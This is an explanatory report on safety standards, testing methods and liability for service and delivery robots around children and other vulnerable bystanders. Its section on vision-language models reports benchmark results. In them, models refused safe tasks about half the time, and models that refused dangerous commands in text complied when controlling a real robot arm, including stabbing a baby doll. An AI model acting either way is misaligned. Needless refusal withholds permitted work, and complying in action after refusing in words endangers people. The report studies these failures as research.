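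| Robot | Within the 2024 draft of ISO 13482? | Other standard or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tray robot in a restaurant | Yes | UL 3300 in North America |
| Sidewalk delivery robot | Yes, unless it counts as an autonomous cargo e-transporter | IEC 63281-2-2 for those transporters |
| Private security robot in a mall | Yes | – |
| Robot used by the police | No | – |
| Floor-cleaning robot at an airport | No | IEC 63327 |
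| Robot lawn mower | No | IEC 60335-2-107 |
| Robot dog sold as a toy | No | Toy safety rules |
| Humanoid performing for a crowd | Yes | – |
| Humanoid in a factory closed to the public | No | ISO 25785-1, in preparation |

The delivery robot is the least certain entry. A small electric vehicle that carries cargo and drives itself sounds very much like a Starship robot, so its maker would have to compare the scopes of the two standards before relying on either. ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several uses if any one of those uses falls under it, so it could cover a floor scrubber that also guides passengers to their gates.

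### Collisions, awareness and a footnote

The draft separates collisions from physical contact during interaction, such as a robot handing someone a cup. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits. This works for a user who has agreed to take the cup, but a child who hugs a delivery robot has made no such agreement, and the manufacturer can't remove the risk by prohibiting hugs.

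Two other definitions also leave much to the risk assessment. The standard defines a "hazardous speed" as the speed of a point on the robot that creates an unacceptable risk, and it defines "hazardous force" in the same way, without giving a number for either. A maker who has studied the crash tests might treat 1.5 meters per second as hazardous near small children, while another who works from healthy adults might set a higher speed. The definition of speed does allow for relative speed, which is an advantage because a child can supply most of the speed in a collision.

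The standard has a separate clause on the robot becoming unstable in a collision, but no heading for the fall of the person it hits, which was usually the greater danger in the EPFL tests. A maker can and should include this fall in the collision hazard, but could easily overlook it when working through the list.

The clause on awareness of robots by humans concerns people who don't notice the machine, which the near-collisions with phone users in Seoul showed is a real problem. But awareness does little to protect a toddler who runs toward the robot or a wheelchair user who has nowhere to go.

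A footnote to the list of referenced standards mentions children and older people. It is attached to ISO 13855, the source of the factory walking speed, and to ISO 15534, which gives body measurements for designing machines. The footnote uses "shall", so anyone who uses these standards must consider whether the numbers suit the robot's "intended users", "especially for elderly people and children".

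The footnote gives no replacement numbers, so a maker has to find a child's running speed elsewhere. It also refers to intended users, and the child most likely to run into a delivery robot is not one of them. A maker could read the footnote literally, reason that only adults place orders, and keep the adult speed. That reading would be hard to defend in a risk assessment that properly accounts for bystanders, but a clearer footnote would rule it out.

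### Whether the revision answers its critics

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 neglects bystanders, crowds and misbehavior. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard proposed either filling these gaps or writing a new standard. Paez-Granados and Billard also ran the EPFL crash tests.

The revision seems to fill the gaps only in part. The foreword of ISO's 2024 draft lists the main changes as a new structure, the removal of person carriers, fuller coverage of wearable robots, and new clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and elevators. The list does not mention crowds, bystanders or misbehavior. The draft defines the user and the operator, but not the bystander. Its clauses on collisions and awareness don't fill the gaps either, because the 2014 edition already had clauses on both subjects.

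Some of the general requirements would still help bystanders. The rules for restarting apply whenever a robot has stopped for a child. The clauses on unauthorized use and unintended operation of controls are relevant to the accident in Wuhan, where a family said another child was operating the robot dog that hit their daughter. A maker could produce a careful design by applying all these requirements to a crowded sidewalk, but could also follow the same headings with a quiet office in mind and produce a much weaker one.

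Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, makes a related objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety depends on how robot and person respond to each other. The robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot detects and does next. For example, the airport travelers started around a cleaning robot just as it set off again. According to Lee, the standard acknowledges such hazards but has no binding criteria or test methods for them.

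The draft has verification headings for both autonomous decisions and awareness, so makers must do some checking, but it sets no common test with a pass mark. Two makers can therefore each report a successful check even if one tested with a single engineer in an empty corridor and the other with a school group. The annex on measuring braking distance is only an example and is not binding.

Lee also rejects the usual engineering remedy of limiting the conditions in which the robot operates. A home robot that is safe only around healthy adults in tidy rooms would be of little use, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in homes. The argument is weaker for robots in public, because an operator can keep a delivery robot away from a kindergarten at closing time and still fill most orders.

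The publication date of the new edition of ISO 13482 remains unsettled. National bodies voted on the draft from August 27 to November 19, 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's catalog still listed it in the approval phase. Final approval requires at least 75% of the votes cast, according to ISO (2026). The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but a webinar title is weak evidence that the standard has been published. A buyer who sees a certificate for "ISO 13482" should therefore ask which edition it covers.

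### Vulnerable people in UL 3300

UL 3300, published in 2024, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in places such as restaurants, grocery stores and banks. It explicitly addresses vulnerable people. UL Standards & Engagement's *Making Robots Safer for Everyone, Including People with Disabilities* (2025) explains that an early draft covered older adults, young children and people with disabilities only in an annex, but the committee later moved these considerations into the main text.

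An engineer designing a speed control reads the clause on speed and may never reach an annex on disability. If the speed clause also mentions people who can't step aside, the engineer has to account for them when choosing the speed.

UL 3300 also warns that the training data for a robot's safety vision system may not have included wheelchairs or walking canes. The detector tests described earlier support this concern, since cane users had the worst results. Other passages cover lights flashing at rates that could trigger seizures and sounds at frequencies that people with hearing loss can still hear. But all of this is guidance, so a robot could probably conform without any test involving a cane.

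A soft cover could protect people whom the sensors miss. ISO (2025) registered a proposal for a test of robot covers that absorb shocks and detect contact. A common test would let a restaurant owner compare covers from different makers. The test would be more useful for children if it included a head of about 2.7 kilograms, like the child dummy's, as well as an adult head.

### Robots that balance

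Humanoids, robot dogs and some wheeled robots can fall if they lose power. Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM, who presented the problem to researchers in 2025, calls stability the number one safety concern with humanoids. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather also proposes classifying these robots by what they can do, where they work and whom they put at risk, because appearance is a poor guide. A humanoid on wheels and one on legs may look alike from the waist up but fail in very different ways.

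ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is the first part of a planned series, ISO 25785, and is now a committee draft. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. For robots elsewhere, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

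The original proposal explains this choice. According to ISO, the industrial robot standards didn't cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excluded balancing robots, and ISO 13482 didn't cover industrial sites. The committee therefore filled a gap, but the first detailed rules for falling robots will protect trained adults at work. Bystanders such as the boy in Xinjiang who stood within reach of a humanoid's kick would still depend on the general service robot standard.

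The IEEE, an international engineering association, also set up a Humanoid Study Group, which produced *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025). Prather told The Robot Report that the study was a starting point, with standards, test protocols and certification still to come. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standardization.

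### Attempts at a broader standard

The ISO 4448 series on public-area mobile robots comes closest to the separate standard that the critics of ISO 13482 wanted. It covers robots on sidewalks and in other places they share with pedestrians, and ISO's committee on intelligent transport systems manages it, rather than the robotics committee. The first part, published in 2024, is an overview in the form of a technical report. Technical reports contain no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it.

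ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), the working draft of ISO 25874, aims to set common requirements for industrial and service robots and was still at an early stage in April 2026. Its scope states that service robots can be used with people "of any age or ability", which is a better starting point than assuming a healthy adult worker. But it excludes robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, including most of those discussed here. Even if the final text protects children well, ISO 13482 would take precedence wherever both standards applied and their requirements differed.

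China adopted the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 36530, in 2018, so criticism of that edition also applies to the Chinese standard. A Chinese framework for humanoid standards followed in early 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its parts. It organizes the standards that committees plan to write, but doesn't specify details such as how far children should stand from a robot at a show.

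### A child's foot in a test

Under IEC 60335-2-107, the standard for robot mowers, a tester puts a model of a child's foot in the mower's way, and the blades must not reach it. The mower doesn't have to predict where a child will run or recognize that the foot belongs to a child. Setting the blades farther back under the housing may be enough.

This test is unusual in its family of standards because IEC 60335-1, the general standard for household appliances, largely leaves out children playing with an appliance. The mower committee evidently decided that it couldn't rely on parents to keep children safe, given how likely children are to be in a garden and how dangerous a spinning blade is.

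The test covers only a model foot in particular positions. The hand of a baby lying on the grass is flatter than a foot and might slide farther under the housing. Anyone who wants the test to cover this case has to add a model hand, but can leave the rest of the standard unchanged.

A committee could take a similar approach to service robots. The 15-kilogram dummy from the crash tests would be a reasonable starting point for testing blows and falls, but a rule based on it would still need a limit for the fall. The mower test is simpler because any contact with a blade is unacceptable, whereas light contact with a slow, soft robot may do no harm.

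### What EU law adds

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. The regulation covers robots as machines and sets the essential safety requirements that standards turn into engineering detail. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has one annex relating it to the directive and another relating it to the regulation.

The regulation protects an "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a machine's danger zone, whether or not they bought or operate the machine. It therefore covers a toddler beside a delivery robot, even though the draft standard doesn't define a bystander. The maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the regulation ties to readily predictable human behavior. Children blocked and hit a robot in Osaka more than ten years ago, so a maker would struggle to argue that such behavior is unpredictable.

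An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed, protected area or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. On a sidewalk, only detection is realistic. The regulation gives no minimum size for a person, so it covers crawling babies as well as adults. A robot whose flat laser scan passes over babies would have difficulty meeting the requirement unless other sensors or a harmless design dealt with the risk.

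The rules are less specific about how people differ. The ergonomics requirement makes designers allow for variation in body size, strength and stamina, but it refers to the operator. Differences among bystanders fall under the general risk assessment, which leaves much more to the manufacturer's judgment.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers products that consumers use or are likely to use, including some supplied as part of a service. When judging whether a product is safe, authorities and makers must consider vulnerable consumers, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. They must also consider whether the look of a product not meant for children appeals to children. A delivery robot with big animated eyes or a restaurant robot with a cat's face could raise that question.

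For a robot already covered by the Machinery Regulation, the General Product Safety Regulation mainly fills gaps. It also focuses on consumers who use the product, a description that fits a diner lifting a plate from a robot much better than a baby crawling past the next table. The Machinery Regulation therefore protects bystanders more firmly, though the General Product Safety Regulation has a clearer list of the people a designer might forget.

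Neither regulation specifies how fast a robot may pass a three-year-old. The law leaves such limits to standards and to each manufacturer's risk assessment, which gives the members of standards committees considerable influence.

### Who sits on the committees

According to DIN, a working group on service robot safety within ISO's robotics committee is responsible for ISO 13482. National standards bodies nominate its experts and vote on the drafts. Companies have a reason to pay for an employee's time and travel to take part, but a parent whose child was knocked over, or a retired person who finds robots hard to avoid, has no employer to do so.

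Lee told IEEE Spectrum that older adults are missing from the groups shaping the standard, although they are often the main intended users of care robots. The process therefore has no direct input from them on how they move and think. Lee also asked whose way of walking should be the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk should count, and argued that a committee can't avoid choosing.

UL 3300 offers some evidence that a standards committee's membership matters. Its committee included J. Bern Jordan, an accessibility researcher at the University of Maryland who has worked on voting machines and kiosks. Jordan told UL Standards & Engagement that people often don't know they are creating barriers, and that a member with accessibility experience may be one of the few who notice. After discussions among its members, the committee moved its provisions on vulnerable people out of the annex,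 though the interview doesn't show that Jordan's presence caused the change.

Adding an older person to a standards committee would not be enough, because one 75-year-old can't represent everyone of that age. The committee would still need measurements of how older people walk, fall and react. Pediatricians, child injury researchers and preschool teachers could represent toddlers, who can't take part themselves. The teachers would probably be the quickest to point out how a group of five-year-olds would treat a robot that always stops.

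Other committees could supply some of the missing data. In July 2026, ISO's ergonomics committee registered a draft on basic human locomotion speed, according to ISO's August update. Its first part will define and measure "normal and steady walking speed". Robot designers would benefit from a better figure than the 1.6 meters per second used for factories, but a walking speed won't cover a six-year-old sprinting out of a doorway, and it may not cover an old woman recovering from a hip fracture, depending on how the committee defines "normal" and "steady".

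## Writing a behavioral specification and testing it

Safety standards let the manufacturer set most of the numbers, and the manufacturer can commit to them in a behavioral specification that others can test. The example below is for a 40-kilogram delivery robot, 60 centimeters wide, whose usual route passes a primary school. No company uses this specification, and a real one would need its own measurements.

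### An illustrative specification

The specification starts with an assumed running speed for the children. An average six-year-old boy sprints at 3.9 meters per second and older pupils are faster, so the specification uses 6 meters per second. Within 100 meters of the school gate, the robot must drive at no more than 0.5 meters per second. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 meters per second squared. With 30 centimeters added for sensor errors, the separation formula gives a minimum distance of 3.8 meters, which the specification rounds up to 4. At the robot's normal speed of 1.5 meters per second, the minimum would be 7.6 meters.

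| Situation | Assumption about people | Trigger | Required action | Fallback | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closing time | Children come out in groups, run and don't watch for robots | 10 minutes before closing until 20 minutes after, within 100 m of the gate | Stay out, or if already inside, drive to the nearest waiting place | If the time or position is uncertain, assume it is closing time | A month of route logs, and tests with a wrong clock and a changed timetable |
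| Person nearby | Anyone may be a child about to run at 6 m/s | A person, or a moving object the software can't identify, within 4 m | Stop, and wait until the area is clear | A soft cover, in case a child runs into the stopped robot | Run-outs with a child dummy from every side, and impact tests that include the fall |
| Child blocks or climbs on the robot | Children may do this on purpose, repeatedly and in groups | Someone blocks the way for 5 seconds, or there is weight on the lid | Keep the brakes on, stay silent, and wait 30 seconds after the child leaves | After the third time, or at once if a child climbs on, alert the remote operator, who sends staff | Staged blocking by adults, and a test that 40 kg on any edge doesn't tip the robot over |
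| Wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk | The person can't step off the curb or easily turn around | Someone comes from either direction where the robot leaves less than 1 m free | Move away from them to the nearest passing place at 0.3 m/s, if the way is clear for 4 m | Stop close to the wall and alert the remote operator, who sends staff | Staged runs with adult wheelchair users, some with the retreat blocked |
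| Contact or fall | Someone on the ground may be out of the sensors' view | The bumper registers contact, or a person disappears from view within 2 m | Stay at rest, with an outside handle that lets an adult roll the robot away | Restart only after the remote operator or staff have checked every side | Tests with a child dummy lying against each side |
| Lost remote connection | Nobody nearby knows how to help the robot | No signal for 0.5 seconds during remote steering, or for 10 seconds otherwise | Stop if the operator was steering, otherwise drive to a waiting place. On a crossing, continue to the nearest clear curb | Staff arrive within 15 minutes | Interrupted and delayed signals at every crossing and narrow stretch |

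On an ordinary sidewalk, a robot that keeps a 4-meter gap has to stop for almost everyone, so it would hardly move at closing time. Even this gap doesn't protect a child who runs out from between parked cars less than 1.8 meters away, because the child reaches the robot before it starts to brake. The first clause therefore keeps the robot off the street for half an hour, which makes a few deliveries late. The other clauses are still needed for pupils who leave late and for a robot that has been delayed near the gate.

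Two of the clauses conflict. One makes the robot stop when a person is near, and another makes it move while a wheelchair user is waiting in front of it. The specification has to define which takes priority, or a programmer will end up deciding. Here, moving away from someone on a narrow sidewalk is an exception to the 4-meter stopping rule, but only if nobody is within 4 meters in the direction of travel. The robot doesn't have to recognize a wheelchair, because the clause applies to anyone who would have less than a meter to get past, including a parent with a stroller.

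The 30-second wait comes from the Shelly trial, and the maker would have to test whether it works for a delivery robot.

### Simulation

A simulator can test thousands of run-outs overnight, varying the speed, angle and hiding place each time. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends using simulation to weed out bad control software before it drives a real robot. It also warns that simulated people behave in a much narrower range of ways than real ones.

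In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), for example, the simulated people in the final tests could see the robot and react to it, "as they would do in reality". Many real people react, but a toddler looking backward doesn't. The simulator also has a "ghost mode", in which people don't see the robot. Testing in this mode would be more important for the school specification, because a robot that avoids collisions only when ghost mode is off relies on the children to get out of its way.

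Simulation can also estimate what happens after contact. *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians* proposes a method that identifies where the robot and bystander would touch, estimates the injuries, and then recommends changes to the robot's design or control. The paper applies the method to Qolo, a mobility device, using walking models based on the movements and body shapes of a man and a child.

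### The child run-out test for cars

A simulator reproduces worn brakes or wet leaves only if someone has modeled them, so the next step is a test track. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a test in which a child runs out from behind parked vehicles. A car drives at 10 to 60 kilometers per hour toward the path of a child dummy moving at 5 kilometers per hour. The smaller of two parked vehicles stands closest to the dummy's path, with the larger one behind it. The test is timed so that, without braking, the car would hit the dummy at a point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front. The laboratory runs the test by day and by night.

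The score depends on the car's speed when it reaches the dummy. In a run at 60 kilometers per hour, a car that avoids contact gets the full point. Contact at up to 10 kilometers per hour earns 0.75 points, up to 20 earns 0.5, up to 30 earns 0.25, and anything faster earns nothing. The run-outs account for half of the points for pedestrians crossing the road.

The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and position, and the laboratory checks a random selection. The laboratory picks three combinations from the standard range and two from an extended range for the daytime tests, and does the same for the night tests. If the manufacturer gave no evidence for its predictions and only one of the three standard tests matches them, the manufacturer loses all the standard points for that scenario. Exaggerating predicted performance is therefore risky, even though the laboratory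 runs only a few tests.

Other variations change the dummy's speed, direction or starting point, or the layout of the parked vehicles. The fastest dummy moves at 8 kilometers per hour, or 2.2 meters per second, which is slower than an average three-year-old's sprint.

Sidewalk robots seem to have no equivalent test in general use. The 2024 draft of the service robot standard, ISO 13482, has no common run-out test with a pass mark. The car test can't be copied unchanged because its lowest speed, 10 kilometers per hour, is above a Starship robot's usual 6. A robot version would need lower speeds than the car test, faster children, and approaches from the side and from behind.

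A robot test should also continue until the dummy has passed the robot or hit it. A car test can end when the car stops, but a child can still run into a stationary robot. The robot test might need two kinds of dummy. Track targets such as the Soft Pedestrian 360 Child, which AB Dynamics (2026) announced as approved by Euro NCAP, show whether a vehicle detects a child and brakes. Measuring injury requires an instrumented dummy like the one in the EPFL crash tests.

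A robot that never moves would pass every run-out test, so a robot's specification should also limit needless stops, above all on curb ramps and crossings. Euro NCAP deals with a similar problem by requiring makers whose cars brake especially hard to provide evidence of few false alarms.

### Staged scenarios and field trials

In a staged scenario, adults who know about the test play pedestrians. They can block the robot, walk backward into its path or follow close behind it. Jafari and colleagues tested their robot with a pedestrian who deliberately challenged it as it tried to overtake him, and the robot handled the challenge each time. The demonstration involved only one man, so it doesn't provide a failure rate, but a tester could script it and repeat it with many people.

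Test results depend heavily on who takes part. Francis and colleagues report several cases in which robots with a good record around their developers later collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realizing it, to keep their distance. A maker who tests the school specification with its own engineers could miss the risk of collisions for the same reason.

Field trials test the robot around people who aren't following a script. An attendant usually walks with the robot, ready to stop it, as Francis and colleagues advise for untested software without a separate safety layer. But children in the Osaka mall mostly mistreated the robot when no adult was supervising them, so an attendant in a bright vest probably prevents some of the behavior that the third clause is meant to handle. Once earlier tests have shown that the robot stops reliably, the attendant should therefore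 watch from a distance in later trials.

### What navigation researchers measure

In their guidelines, Francis and dozens of colleagues from universities and companies set out eight principles for robots that move among people, starting with safety. Their idea of safety includes not causing people to injure themselves, so it would cover the bus passengers in Tallinn. They also point out that a robot may need to drive more slowly in a daycare center than in an office with the same layout.

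The measurements they recommend are narrower. For safety, the main ones are the number of collisions with people, the smallest distance to a person, and the shortest time to collision. None of them records how hard the robot hit someone or whether the person fell, so a brush against a coat sleeve and a blow to a child's head each count as one collision.

Another common measure is the share of time a robot stays at least half a meter from people. *SONG* (2026), a simulator for testing robot navigation, uses it alongside collision counts. Half a meter may be a reasonable limit for politeness, but a child running at 3 meters per second covers that distance in 0.17 seconds.

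An average distance can hide a dangerously close pass. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, uses ten numerical measures, including the average of the minimum distances to people. If a robot passes 99 people at 1 meter and one at 5 centimeters, that average is 0.99 meters. Francis and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole distribution, including the outliers. For the school specification, the maker should also report the speed of every contact, which part of the body the robot touched, and whether the person fell.

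### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the robot completes 300 run-outs without touching the dummy while moving. By the rule of three, the true chance of contact in each trial could still be as high as 1%. The rule follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if p is the chance of contact in each. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

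The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 100 children a day came close enough to collide with the robot, a 1% failure rate would mean 190 contacts over a 190-day school year. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or 2,500 hours of testing at five minutes per trial.

A single contact raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The maker would then need about 470 trials in all, with no further contact, to bring the bound back to 1%. The calculation is invalid if the maker stops the test early or leaves out the failed run because "the dummy was set up wrong", unless the rules for doing so were fixed in advance.

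The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real encounters. Three hundred runs at the same corner on one dry afternoon are closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials, and they can't show whether the brakes work in the wet. A software update can also change the failure rate, so the maker can't automatically count earlier trials.

The bound does not cover kinds of behavior that were not tested. If all 300 dummies ran upright across the robot's path, the robot could still hit every crawling baby. Splitting the trials evenly among six kinds of behavior gives 50 trials and a 6% bound for each kind. These separate bounds are more informative than the single 1% bound, because a good average over other children does not protect a child who likes to hide behind robots.

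Testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates for every kind of behavior, so the maker also needs other evidence. Measured braking distances, the failure rate of a safety-rated sensor and the speed calculation can support a claim that would take decades of run-out tests to establish. The tests are then mainly useful for finding mistakes in the assumptions behind the claim.

### Robots steered by language and vision models

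Some robots now use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces a decision in words or code. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's version as a high-level brain that plans the task and leaves detailed movements to another model. Such a model may have learned that hot coffee shouldn't go to a toddler, which a laser scanner can't detect. Researchers call this kind of knowledge *semantic safety*.

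Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well AI models judge physical safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presented the first and also tried out rules for robots written in ordinary language. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos, and 164 images paired with rules about what the robot can handle. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity, and decide whether telling her would reduce the risk.

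In September 2025, the three leading models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was only 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognizing risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. The best model at timing, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed the last moment for preventing an injury by 0.75 seconds on average. A child running at 3 meters per second covers more than 2 meters in that time.

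These models are now more than a year old. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao et al., 2026) tested newer models on 1,632 tasks in homes, workplaces and public places. For each task, the model had to explain the danger, choose a response (such as going ahead, adding a safety condition or handing over to a human) and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right for 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of image sequences.

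Most of its failures were not reckless. It told the robot to go ahead without a precaution in only 4.6% of the single-image tasks that called for one, but it held back in 49.2% of the tasks that were safe. A delivery robot this cautious would stop often, sometimes in front of people who can't get around it.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's other software and asks a human when it is unsure. According to Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 also beats other leading models at detecting people nearby, and it stopped a humanoid when someone came close. But Google's terms in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbid using the model for safety-critical work, including in transportation. A maker could use it to plan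 a route, but could not rely on it to stop the robot in front of a child.

A model that answers correctly in text may choose differently when it controls a machine. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text. Six of them then controlled a real robot arm by directing its gripper, and refused in only 18% of 612 trials. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. GPT-5.6 Sol refused this every time in text but never on the real robot.

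The models sometimes failed to recognize the doll, and one described it as "a white bag-like object". Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun, which suggests that the models mostly check for danger once, at the start, whereas a child on a sidewalk usually appears later. The experiment tested harmful orders to a robot arm rather than collisions, so its percentages don't apply to delivery robots, but a similar gap between the models' words and actions probably exists there.

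Text and image tests also don't show how long the model's answer takes to reach the brakes, whether the wheels slip, or whether the camera would have seen the child. If the robot relied on the model to stop and the model took one second to respond, the gap in the school specification would grow from 3.8 to 8.4 meters, even if every answer were correct. The protective stop should therefore run on a separate system that the model can't override. The maker has to test the whole robot on the track, with the model switched on and giving bad commands.

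### Testing with real children

There is no good case for asking a real child to run at a moving robot in a run-out test while the robot's ability to stop is still in doubt. The test would expose the child to the danger it is meant to measure. A parent can consent on the child's behalf, but the child gains little from taking part, and a dummy can provide most of the same information.

Leaving children out of testing entirely is also a problem, because the maker then learns how they behave around the robot only after deployment, when the children near it are in effect test subjects without having been asked. A better approach is to record how fast and in which directions children move outside the school when no robot is there, and then have dummies and simulated children repeat those movements. Researchers can also watch children with a robot whose drive motors are disconnected, to see who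 climbs on it and where they put their hands.

A supervised trial near real children should come last, at a speed that earlier tests have shown is unlikely to injure them on contact. Francis and colleagues call for informed consent, respect for privacy and, for academic studies, ethics board approval where required. Individual consent is impossible on a public sidewalk, but the operator can at least tell the school and parents in advance, offer another route, delete recordings it doesn't need, and let a teacher end the trial without giving a reason.

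### Remote operators

Three of the six fallbacks in the specification depend on a remote operator, who can see that a child is sitting on the lid or that a wheelchair user is stuck. An operator helps much less when someone suddenly runs out. Suppose transmitting the video and the command takes 0.3 seconds in total and the operator needs one second to react. At 0.5 meters per second, the required gap grows from 3.8 meters to more than 10. The robot's own sensors must therefore be able to stop it while the operator is steering, and its speed limits must apply to the operator too, as the impact tests of the litter-collecting robot showed.

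The maker should specify the longest video delay at which remote steering is still allowed, and the robot should check the delay continuously, because a picture that is two seconds old can look normal to the operator. Specifying an average delay is inadequate because the average can be low even if the video sometimes freezes, which is when remote steering is dangerous.

Staffing also limits how much help robots can get. If one operator looks after 12 robots, and each needs two and a half minutes of help every hour, the operator is busy half the time. When requests come at random, about half of them have to wait. Requests near schools will also tend to come at the same time, because schools across a city close at similar times. A cautious vision-language model adds to the load. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model to make safer decisions, its overall score rose, but it also handed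 over to a human more often when the robot could have recovered by itself.

A company that relies on remote help should specify how many robots each operator handles, how long the slowest 1% of requests wait, and how soon someone can reach the robot on foot. It should test these figures at the busiest time of day. The robot should also record who or what is in control at every moment, a detail missing from the police report on the Arizona State University accident.

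## Who is liable when a bystander is hurt

A record of who or what was steering a robot matters most after an accident, because who has to pay can depend on it. As Zheng Fei points out in 方's article, Chinese law doesn't treat a robot as an independent wrongdoer, so the injured person has to find a person or company behind it to pay.

### Operators, makers, venues and other people

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person usually has to prove that the company running the robot owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. A company can be negligent even if the robot worked as designed, for example by continuing to send robots past a school at closing time after several near misses there.

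Under product liability law in the European Union and China, and for many defects in the United States, a maker has to compensate people injured by its defective product even if the maker was careful. This is called *strict liability*. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. A robot whose flat laser scan passes above a crawling baby could have a defective design even though every part works as specified.

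The operator of a shop, restaurant or station may also be liable for what happens on its premises. China's Civil Code makes these operators pay if they fail in their duty to keep people safe and someone is hurt. A claim against the operator is often the easiest to start, because a family knows which restaurant it was in but may not know who built the robot or wrote its software.

If a third person causes the injury, the Civil Code makes that person liable, and a venue that failed in its duty bears a supplementary share. In the Wuhan accident, if another child was operating the robot dog, the claim would be first against that child's guardians, then against the shop for whatever they could not pay.

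One collision can lead to several of these claims. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University quoted by 方, says that when hardware and software cause an injury together, it is hard to divide responsibility among the developer, operator and user.

### The Chaozhou judgment

In March 2024, a restaurant robot in Chaozhou, in southern China, knocked down a child under four who was running around the restaurant. The fall or the blow cut the child above the left eye. The restaurant advanced part of the medical costs and waived the bill for the meal, but the two sides couldn't agree on compensation. The family sued in the Xiangqiao District People's Court for a little over 10,000 yuan, roughly $1,400.

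The family argued that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had asked the mother several times to watch the child, had gone along to the hospital, and had paid costs. It asked the court to dismiss the claim.

The court held that the restaurant had not proved that it met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found the child's guardian at fault for lax supervision. After weighing both failures, it made the restaurant bear 50% of the loss.

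The restaurant lost partly because it could not prove that staff had warned the mother. They may well have done so, but a spoken warning leaves no record and does not change the robot's speed or route. The judge, Xie Zefen, later advised restaurants to put up clear signs, plan the robot's routes sensibly, inspect the machine regularly, train staff and tell customers where it drives. Of these measures, only route planning and inspections would help a three-year-old who is already running.

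As 方 reports it, the court based its ruling on the restaurant's precautions and the mother's supervision. The ruling leaves open whether the robot should have detected the child or stopped sooner, which would be questions for a claim against the maker. The award was half of the claim, only about 5,000 yuan, so few families would go to court over a similar cut, and a restaurant chain could pay several such awards for less than the price of better robots.

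### Careless children and careless parents

Most legal systems don't expect a small child to be careful. In Germany, a child under seven bears no responsibility for an accident, and the limit rises to ten for accidental collisions with motor vehicles. The American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law, which many US courts follow, treats children under five as incapable of negligence. It compares older children with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Under either rule, the child in Chaozhou could not have been at fault.

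The Chaozhou court reduced the award because of the guardian's fault, so the child's side bore half the loss. Most US courts would not count a parent's carelessness against the child's own claim, although it can reduce what the parent recovers for medical bills. In states where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, a jury may still assign part of the blame to the parent, which has much the same effect as reducing the child's award.

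Signs may not be enough to protect a venue from liability, as a South Korean case that didn't involve a robot shows. In May 2023, a two-year-old at a kids' café in Busan was on a trampoline meant for schoolchildren, collided with a 12-year-old and broke both bones in the lower leg. *Kids Café Liable for Toddler's Injury on Trampoline* (Korean Law Demystified!, 2025) reports that the café had a separate trampoline for toddlers and a chart showing which areas suited which ages. The court still held the café liable and ordered it to pay each parent 500,000 won, but found the parents partly responsible for letting the child use the wrong trampoline.

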